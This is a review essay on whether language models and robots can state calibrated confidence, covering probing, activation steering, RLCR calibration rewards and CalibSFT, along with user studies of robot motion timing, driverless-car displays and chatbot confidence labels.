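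Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models often overstate their confidence, and the figure also depends on how someone asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence ratings from 0 to 100 with ratings in a second format. The correlation between them was 0.126, far below the 0.60 that the study had set in advance as the minimum for a stable measure. *DirEAG* (2026) concludes from earlier research that stated confidence contains useful information but should not be treated as a calibrated probability by default.

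A model that states the wrong confidence may lack a good estimate of its own accuracy, or it may have one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In the second case, engineers only need to make the stated confidence match the internal estimate. Several groups have looked for such an estimate inside models, and others have trained models to state their confidence more accurately.

### Reading an estimate with a probe

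A probe is a formula that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂, … are the activations, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, and b is a constant. For example, with weights of 0.2 and −0.1 and a constant of 0.3, activations of 3 and 1 give an estimate of 0.8, while activations of 1 and 2 give 0.3. A real layer has thousands of activations. To find the weights, researchers ask a model many questions, record its activations and how often it answers each question correctly, and choose the values that bring the estimates closest to those results. They then test the probe on other questions. The model does not change during this process and is not given the record of right and wrong answers.

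*CALIBER* (2026) points out that the right confidence estimate depends on when it is made. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before it starts an attempt, the best estimate of its chance of success is 0.6. Once it has written an answer, the best estimate of whether that answer is correct may be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning and the answer are additional evidence.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, estimated a model's accuracy from its activations before it began to answer. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and measured accuracy on a question as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe,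 which used activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, explained up to 85% of the variation in the ratings.

### The angle between accuracy and stated confidence

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between Miao and Ungar's two probes was below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that the number it writes is wrong because the model does not use the accuracy signal when writing it.

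Right angles are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Two probes at right angles can also give identical estimates. For example, if two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first (weights 1 and 0) is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second (weights 0 and 1), but their estimates never differ. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, but angles between sets have the same weakness. The average angles were between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

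Miao and Ungar used another method and got a different result. They subtracted a model's average activations when its stated confidence was low from those when it was high, which gave a direction for stated confidence. They found a direction for accuracy in the same way. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the two directions partly aligned, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of getting it right.

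The experiment does not fit that explanation well. The combined prompt asks for the rating first and then the solution. Miao and Ungar report taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written either, so the reasoning cannot have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have. The two figures also come from different layers, 21 and 15.

### Steering the stated figure

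Miao and Ungar then tried to change the model's stated confidence by adding a direction to its activations, a method called steering. To find the direction, they asked each question with 11 different notes in the prompt that encouraged confidence levels from very low to very high. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated less than 25% confidence from the average when it stated more than 75%. Because both averages came from the same question, its difficulty and topic could not explain the difference.

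Adding this direction raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with the strongest addition and 18% with the strongest subtraction. A direction built from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on general knowledge questions, although only slightly for Qwen. Directions taken from the original models also shifted the stated confidence of their chat versions.

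Pushing every answer by the same amount cannot calibrate a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, so Miao and Ungar chose a separate push for each question:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of answering correctly. A correction fitted on separate questions improves the calibration of this estimate.
2. A curve, also fitted on separate questions, gives the average confidence the model states at each steering strength.
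3. The system reads the curve backwards to find the strength that should make the model state the probe's estimate, and applies it while the model rates its confidence.

Qwen stated an average confidence of 66% on MATH without steering, 49% at a steering strength of −0.25, and 36% at −0.50. If the probe estimates a 40% chance of success, the system would use a strength of about −0.4.

The method greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH, as the table shows. All three models assigned far too high a probability to their answers.

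| Model | ECE of answer probability | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering | Reduction by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the reduction as four- to sevenfold, which does not match their own results. They also averaged 50 confidence ratings for each question. A user would normally see a single rating, which would vary more than the average.

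The steering method is presented as narrowing the gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal estimate, but the tests compare stated confidence with accuracy, so they measure calibration. Part of the improvement in faithfulness follows from the design, since the system pushes the model to state whatever the probe estimates. A developer could give users the same information by showing them the probe's estimate, without steering the model. Steering is more useful as an experiment, because it shows that changing the targeted activations changes the stated number.

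### A reward for stating the right probability

Developers can instead train a model to state better confidence. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by being certain when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

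reward = z − (q − z)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) scores a model's stated confidence by the squared gap between q and z, where q is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This squared gap is the Brier score, one of the scoring rules that give the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.

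Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when it is right and loses 0.49 when it is wrong. On average, that is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. If it states 1, it earns 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. For any chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

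The reward is therefore highest when q equals p. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honest confidence of 0.7 would lose 0.21 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would lose nothing. Some other scoring rules have the same problem even with the reward for correctness. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. An answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an absurd answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward works for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

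The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness and with ways of estimating confidence afterwards. The last three columns show averages over six other sets of questions, including general knowledge, mathematics and science.

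| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
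| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, it gave the best calibration of these methods, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 0.21. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Damani and colleagues asked it the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers. The total should not have exceeded 1, but it often did on unfamiliar kinds of question.

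RLCR's reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. The model trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on HotpotQA when it stated its confidence without first analysing its uncertainty. The model trained for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when Damani and colleagues told it to analyse its uncertainty.

The advantage was smaller in mathematics. A model trained with RLCR on mathematics problems had the same ECE on them as the separate classifier (0.10), but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.67 compared with 0.78). Adding a short phase of training on examples written by a larger model closed that gap, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

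### What calibration training changes inside a model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to answer factual questions with the same reward that Damani and colleagues use. They write it as 2p − p² for a right answer, which equals 1 − (p − 1)², and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence.

Accuracy barely changed with training, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers for which the model stated a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. For confidence above 0.5, the share fell from 92.4% to 34.9%, but another comparison in the paper gives 3.2% after training. Unless the questions differed greatly, one of the thresholds is probably mislabelled. The paper calls the confident errors "epistemic" and the others "aleatoric", which has little to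 do with the usual distinction between ignorance and chance.

The comparison with simpler methods shows why the drop in confident errors is a better result than the low ECE alone. Rescaling the original model's confidence with a single number reduced the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69.4% of wrong answers still had high confidence. Training the model to copy target confidences from examples reduced confident errors almost as much as the scoring rule did. However, it lowered the share of answers exactly matching the reference from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%, while training with the scoring rule raised it to 27.4%.

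To find what training had changed inside the model, Guo, Gu and colleagues compared the predictions of the original and trained models at every position in the text. The predictions differed mainly at the digits of the confidence score and hardly at all in the reasoning. They then used centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in the two models and gives a score of 1 if the patterns are identical. The score was close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that the model already represented something related to confidence, and that training mainly changed how it turned this into a number.

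The result fits that conclusion but does not establish it. The measure mostly reflects the largest differences among activations, so it could miss a small new signal strong enough to change one digit. It also doesn't show whether the existing signal was about accuracy, the difficulty of the question or something else.

Training the model to give warnings while it reasoned had a larger effect on its later layers. The model could write an "uncertain" marker at any step. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the chance of a right answer, the marker raises the expected score when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), which is when p is below about 57%. The rewards in effect set this threshold, but the model still had to learn when its chance of being right fell below it. Across six sets of questions, the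 share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

### Confidence levels a model rarely tries

The proof behind RLCR shows which stated confidence earns the most reward, but a model can learn this only by trying different values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined three reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, before any confidence training. All three stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they most often gave the same few high values whether their answers were right or wrong.

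During reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat a choice that earned more than average. For a value i, the push towards stating it more often is:

push = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model states the value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the model's current average reward. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards a better value that it rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model can state only 0.95 or 0.5. The average Brier penalty is 0.4525 for stating 0.95 and 0.25 for stating 0.5. If the model states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the push towards it is about 0.002. If it states both values equally often, the push is about 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

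Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that the training did not improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This claim seems too strong, since AUROC, which measures that separation, rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 afterwards in their own mathematics tests.

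CalibSFT teaches a language model to use the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The method samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones a target of 0.3, and the average target is still 0.6. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the method selects training examples so that each target value appears equally often. The model learns reasoning only from the right responses but learns confidence from all of them.

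Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other questions. It also raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other questions, and slightly improved accuracy on both. CalibSFT also improved four other training methods, but it was less dependable when used alone. On questions outside mathematics, it reduced calibration error but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

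These results suggest that some of a model's poor calibration comes from a tendency to state high confidence. Correcting this tendency helps most when the model has a good signal to base its stated confidence on instead.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and read its estimate with a linear probe, trained at the same time, instead of asking the model to state its confidence. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy on unfamiliar topics (r = 0.04). After training, the probe's estimates correlated with accuracy at r = 0.73, although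 some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

They compared the estimates with two quantities, accuracy and consistency. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, whether or not that option was right. It was one minus the evenness that Sequeira and Gervasio used to study Frogger agents, calculated from the probabilities of the options instead of the shares of actions. For example, if a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 otherwise.

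On arithmetic, where the test questions were close to the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (r = 0.99) and less closely with its consistency (r = 0.84). On medicine, where training and test questions covered separate specialities, the estimates correlated more closely with consistency (r = 0.94) than with accuracy (r = 0.81). They were high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was much lower than that on questions where it always chose the same wrong answer.

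The confidence estimates of models trained on arithmetic switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested the models on science or medicine. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the estimates also moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training data (r = 0.49). The estimates began to track consistency early in training and continued to do so on new subjects. They began to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data.

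Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the network can use how settled its answer is. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, like that of an observer who has watched the model answer many similar questions and remembers which ones it got wrong. A probe halfway through the network could still track consistency but could barely track accuracy. The network therefore represents consistency before it computes its final output.

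Consistency is a useful guide when a capable model usually gives the right answer. In medicine, consistency had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, much higher than the models' stated confidence had before training. But consistency cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. If a model has learned the wrong capital of a country from its training data, it may give that answer as consistently as a correct one. Yona and colleagues count a model as confident if it would repeat its answer, so under their definition, high stated confidence in the wrong capital would be faithful.

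The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, and after training, the networks could predict their accuracy but could no longer answer the questions. A larger model that works through a problem might notice an error it would otherwise repeat. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematics question on which a very small model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer while its activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This shows that a model's activations can indicate uncertainty even when its answers are consistent, but a single example does not show how often this happens.

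### Whether the model has access to what a probe finds

Miao and Ungar conclude that models state the wrong confidence because of "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their argument has the following steps:

1. A probe can predict from a model's activations how often the model will answer correctly.
2. The activations therefore contain an estimate of the model's accuracy.
3. The model's stated confidence differs from this estimate.
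4. The model therefore knows how accurate it is but fails to say so.

There is solid evidence that a language model's stated confidence differs from what a good probe estimates. In Miao and Ungar's tests, stated confidence was poorly calibrated before steering and much better calibrated after steering made it follow the probe's estimate.

How well probes predict accuracy depends on the questions. Miao and Ungar calibrated their models on the same set of mathematics problems they used to train the probe, which is where Yax and colleagues would expect accuracy tracking to work best. Damani and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA, even though they had trained it on such questions, and 0.53 on other questions. The two results are compatible because Damani and colleagues probed the final layer of a different model, after it had answered. But the results show that a linear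 probe can't find an accurate internal estimate in every model and task.

Even a successful probe may show only that someone could calculate an estimate from the activations. Suppose the can robot often slips on wet floors, and its camera picks up their glare. An engineer with a record of the slips could train a probe to predict them from the camera's signals. The robot has the information, but it has no estimate of the risk unless it has learned to connect glare with slipping. The probe adds that connection, using the engineer's record. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) makes the related point that language models cannot calculate their own accuracy without an outside source of correct answers.

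A probe could likewise learn to recognise long geometry problems from a model's activations and predict failure because the model tends to fail at them. It would then be using the type of question, which anyone could identify from the text. One way to check is to train a second probe to predict the same model's accuracy from another model's activations, or from only the words of the question. If the second probe does equally well, the signal is not special knowledge that the model has about itself. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares such a signal with a baseline built from word frequencies. The signal appeared very early in the response in five sets of results on mathematics problems, but in two of them it did no better than the baseline.

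Concluding that the model itself knows the accuracy information in its activations also requires evidence that it uses that information. Researchers could test this by changing activations along the accuracy direction and observing whether the model states a different confidence, declines more questions or checks its answer more often. Miao and Ungar's main steering experiments instead changed activations along the direction for stated confidence. They show that this direction affects the stated number, but they don't show that the model uses the accuracy signal. If it doesn't, it is misleading to say that the model knows its accuracy and fails to report it, much as it would be to say that the robot knows about wet floors.

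Some training methods assume that a language model has access to its internal confidence. One prompt tested in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it has "perfect privileged access" to that confidence. This instruction may change what the model writes, but it does not give the model that access.

Training with a scoring rule gives better evidence that a model can access its internal estimate, because the model has to produce the number itself. RLCR raised the AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of questions from 0.54 to 0.68, so the model must have learned to use some signal that carries over to new subjects. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that this signal is mainly consistency. If so, Miao and Ungar are partly right, since models can learn to report how settled their answers are but mostly don't without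 training. But the same training would not teach them to report when a settled answer is wrong.

Even after training, a model can be confident in a wrong answer, which limits what its stated confidence can do. Guo, Gu and colleagues had a model search for evidence and answer again when its confidence was low. Their trained model searched for 48% of the questions and got 41.6% exactly right, compared with 28.4% when an untrained model searched for every question. Part of the gain probably came from better answers without a search. But when the model was confident in a wrong answer, it did not search, so it did not retrieve the evidence that could have corrected it.

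## What people conclude from a displayed confidence

Even if the can robot's estimate is well calibrated and its lamp follows the estimate exactly, the caretaker may take the amber light for a low battery. She may instead read it correctly as doubt and trust the robot less, but still let it search the same places as before. Or she may use it to step in when a search is likely to fail. To test whether a display works, researchers can ask people what it means, ask how much they trust the machine, or count how often they choose correctly with and without it. A good result on one test is weak evidence for a good result on the others. For example, the Tetris trainers who saw an uncertainty graph clearly reacted to it, but their agents played no better.

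### How timing changes an arm's apparent confidence

People form an impression of a robot's confidence even when it has no lamp or screen. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* that the timing of a movement is enough. Their robot arm always carried a cup along the same path from a table to a handover point. They varied only the speed, the changes of speed and the pauses.

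Zhou and colleagues first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words, to avoid suggesting an interpretation. Many called the movement natural or jerky, and many called the robot careful, deliberate or hesitant. Some guessed that the cup was full and others that it was empty. The researchers turned these answers into seven-point scales, and another 40 people used them to rate slow and fast movements with and without a pause.

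| Rating | Faster movement | A pause |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | higher (p = 0.0013) | lower (p < 0.0001) |
| Competence | no significant effect | lower (p < 0.0001) |
| Naturalness | no significant effect | lower (p < 0.0001) |
| Disposition | no significant effect | more negative (p < 0.0001) |
| Weight of the cup | lighter (p < 0.0001) | no significant effect |

Pausing changed perceived confidence more than speed did. In another test with 40 people, the arm seemed less confident the more often it changed speed. When it changed speed only once, it seemed more confident if it slowed down than if it sped up, perhaps because people expect an arm to slow down before it hands something over.

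Slowing a robot's arm to express doubt also makes the cup look heavier, and adding a pause to express doubt also makes the robot look less competent. Looking less competent could be a problem for a robot that pauses only when its estimate is poor, since people may value it less than a robot that never pauses but makes more mistakes.

### An observer who infers precision

Participants commented that a pausing robot seemed to be planning or trying to locate something. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of an observer who thinks this way. The observer assumes that the robot starts with a belief about its surroundings, and that this belief has a precision τ₀, the inverse of its variance. As the robot moves, it keeps making observations that add to its precision, and it sees better when it moves slowly:

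τ_final = τ₀ + Σ Δtᵢ × τ_obs / (1 + r|vᵢ|)

Here Δtᵢ is the time spent on one stretch of the path, vᵢ is the speed on that stretch, τ_obs is the precision the robot gains per unit of time while standing still, and r sets how quickly its view gets worse with speed. The observer also assumes that the robot prefers timings with a low cost:

C = kT + 1/τ_final

T is the duration of the whole movement, and k is the weight the robot gives to saving time. The probability of a timing is proportional to e^(−λC), so timings with a lower C are more likely, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the starting precision from the timing.

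Suppose the robot can choose between two timings that last equally long. A steady movement adds 0.1 to its precision, and a movement with a pause adds 1. If a sure robot starts with a precision of 1, pausing lowers 1/τ_final from 0.91 to 0.50, a reduction of 0.41. If an unsure robot starts at 0.5, pausing lowers it from 1.67 to 0.67, a reduction of 1. Pausing therefore reduces 1/τ_final more for the unsure robot. With λ = 1, the sure robot pauses 60% of the time and the unsure one 73%. An observer who initially thought the robot was equally likely to be sure or unsure would put the probability that it is unsure at 55% after seeing a pause, and the probability that it is sure at 60% after seeing a steady movement.

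The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of eight timings. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of values for r, k and λ and chose the one that made this correlation highest. The same procedure reached only about 0.3 on random data, so the model can't fit just any data. But the best value of r was the highest they tried, so a higher value might fit better. They also did not test the model on new timings, and they point out that a good fit to these ratings doesn't guarantee that a robot could use the model to generate useful timings.

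The researchers set the arm's timing in these experiments, so the timing did not reflect any belief held by the arm. Hough and Schlangen (2017) instead linked a robot's movement speed to its confidence in its decision. Leusmann and colleagues report that people could understand how certain that robot was.

### Commitment and vigilance

Speed and pauses put a robot's confidence on a single scale, but an unsure robot can behave in several ways. It can move closer to get a better look, stop, or back away. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) describe this behaviour with two numbers between −1 and 1. Commitment is how far the robot moves towards its goal or withdraws from it. Vigilance is how much of its movement is for checking its surroundings.

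They calculate both numbers from Laban Movement Analysis, a system that choreographers and movement researchers use to describe how people move. It rates a movement's weight (strong or light), time (sudden or sustained), flow (controlled or free) and space (direct or roundabout), here from −1 to 1:

commitment = c₁ × weight + c₂ × time

vigilance = v₁ × flow − v₂ × space

Each pair of coefficients adds up to 1. If both are 0.5, a strong movement (weight 1) with neutral timing (time 0) has a commitment of 0.5.

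To turn this into motion, Bector and colleagues split the velocity of the robot's hand into a part directed at the goal, which expresses commitment, and a part at right angles to it, which expresses vigilance. Suppose the hand is 0.5 metres from a cup and moves towards it at 0.08 metres per second while moving sideways at 0.06 metres per second. Its direction of view then turns around the cup by 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees, per second. If the hand stopped moving sideways, it would show commitment but no vigilance.

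Combinations of approaching, pausing, retreating, circling the target and twitching produce the behaviours in the table below. The coordinates describe each state in its pure form. A fifth state, inactivity, has a value of −1 on both scales and involves no motion that people could recognise.

| Intended state | Commitment | Vigilance | Motion in the video | Viewers who chose this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
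| Confident | 1 | −1 | direct approach with one pause | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| Curious | 1 | 1 | approach with two pauses and sideways looks | 29 of 55 (53%) |
| Hesitant | about 0 | about 0 | five pauses and three slow retreats | 34 of 55 (62%) |
| Fearful | −1 | 1 | four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 of 55 (69%) |

The last column comes from an online study in which 55 people watched animations of an arm approaching an object. They described each animation in their own words and then chose from six answers: the four states, "none" and "other". Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, but people saw all four animations together and could find some answers by elimination, so comparing the results with that figure overstates how well people recognized the states. The free descriptions avoid this problem, and the most common words in them were "confident", "curious" and "scared"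 for three of the animations and "confused" for the hesitant one.

Viewers most often mistook curiosity for hesitation (13 people) and hesitation for fear (14 people). A second part of the study helps explain why they mistook hesitation for fear. Bector and colleagues changed one feature of a movement at a time and asked which version expressed the state more strongly. Longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach strengthened both hesitation and fear. Of 20 such changes, 13 produced a clear preference. The preference was clearest for the number of retreats, with 54 people finding five retreats more hesitant than one and one person disagreeing.

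In this model, hesitation and fear both involve high uncertainty but differ in how well the robot judges it can cope with a threat. A viewer who tells them apart therefore learns more about the danger the robot expects than about how sure it is. As with the emotional iCub and NAO robots, the viewer can recognise the emotion without knowing what caused it.

The study also cannot show that a working robot's confidence was justified, because the animated arm did not estimate anything. Bector and colleagues set every pause and retreat by hand, and they acknowledge that their model does not yet calculate these from what a robot perceives. A robot that moved confidently whenever its camera misidentified an object would pass the same recognition test. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the robot's calibration and faithfulness separately.

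### A car that displays 20%

People's trust in a machine may change after they recognise its display. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Uncertainty on Display*, where 26 participants walked across a simulated street in virtual reality. It was night, and the street had no traffic lights or marked crossing. A driverless car approached from the right, stopped, and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In a practice round, a car had driven past without stopping, and nobody told the participants that the car would now always stop.

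The car expressed its confidence about the pedestrian either on a screen at the front or by braking unevenly. Everyone met all four versions:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | "Pedestrian Detected" and 90%, with steady braking | "Pedestrian Detected" and 20%, with steady braking |
| Motion | slows from 11 to 4 m/s, speeds up to 6, then stops | slows from 11 to 2 m/s, speeds up to 7, then stops |

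Participants trusted the car more with the screen than with uneven braking (p = 0.001), and more at high confidence than at low (p = 0.003). They also felt safer with the screen and at high confidence (p < 0.001 for both), and safest when the screen showed 90%. They found the low-confidence braking significantly less intuitive than the high-confidence braking, but found 20% and 90% on the screen about equally intuitive. On average, the car seemed more confident with the screen than with uneven braking, even when the screen showed 20%.

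Luo and colleagues suggest that the steadier braking may explain that last result. It could also explain much of the rest. Both versions with a screen braked steadily, while both versions without one slowed, sped up and slowed again, even when the car was supposed to be confident. A pedestrian has good reason to distrust a car that accelerates towards her. No version combined steady braking with a blank screen, so the experiment can't show that the percentage raised trust. The comparison between 90% and 20% is more informative because only the number changed, and people did respond to it.

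It is harder to say whether they were right to respond to the displayed confidence. The car stopped every time, so trust in the 20% car was as justified as trust in the 90% car. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but waiting would only have wasted time in this simulation.

The number could also mislead a pedestrian because it showed how confident the car was that it had understood her intention, when she needs to know whether the car will stop. A cautious car that is only 20% sure someone wants to cross may stop anyway, as this one did, so the probability of stopping is close to 100%. The 20% could therefore be perfectly calibrated for her intention and still be far below the chance that the car stops. It also appeared next to the words "Pedestrian Detected" and above a green crossing, both of which suggest that she can cross.

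Some participants did not recognise the number as confidence. In interviews, seven understood it as the car's certainty and six as its accuracy in detecting them, but four thought it was the battery level. Participants most often interpreted uneven braking as hesitation (seven people), but three thought it was a system error and three thought the car was changing its mind.

Twelve people said that knowing the car's uncertainty made them feel safer, and ten said it made them feel less safe. One person felt insecure about crossing even at 95% confidence. The effect may also depend on what is at stake. Luo and colleagues describe a study of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues, in which displaying confidence changed little except how predictable the robot seemed.

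### What chatbot users take "confidence" to mean

A percentage beside a chatbot's answer might seem easier to understand, because there is no car whose battery it could refer to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used such tools at least weekly, and showed them mock answers to a medical question marked 85% or 30%. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the figure in different ways:

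- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is correct
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several people moved between these meanings within one interview. Each meaning calls for different behaviour. If 85% is the probability that the answer is correct, the whole answer may be wrong, and a careful user would check it before taking a medicine. If it is the share of the answer that is correct, an answer with 20 statements contains three errors, and she should look for them. If it shows how closely the answer follows a source, she should ask whether the source is good. If it means that the system has already checked the answer, she has no reason to do anything. Calibration in its usual sense applies only to the first meaning.

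In practice, people seldom use confidence figures. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 42% said so about games and role-playing. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

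### A large experiment with random labels

Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Half of the prepared answers were wrong. One recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing.

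People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62 (p < 0.001). Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The displayed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. Trust was highest with a simple label and lowest with a percentage, though most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

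The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so an answer marked 85% was no more likely to be correct than one marked 30%. This design isolates the effect of the display on people's opinions, but it also means that relying on the display could not have improved their judgement. The small size of the effect suggests that people would respond too little to an accurate display. If the percentages had been calibrated, an answer marked 85% would have been nearly three times as likely to be right as one marked 30%, yet opinions differed by only 0.15 on a five-point scale. However, each person saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the display was reliable.

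The next screen showed whether the answer was right. People who learned that it was right trusted the chatbot 1.9 standard deviations more than those who learned that it was wrong. The type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust (p = 0.115) or on the overall impression (p = 0.132). But a confidence figure has to help users before they know whether the answer is right, so the display's small effect before the reveal is the relevant one.

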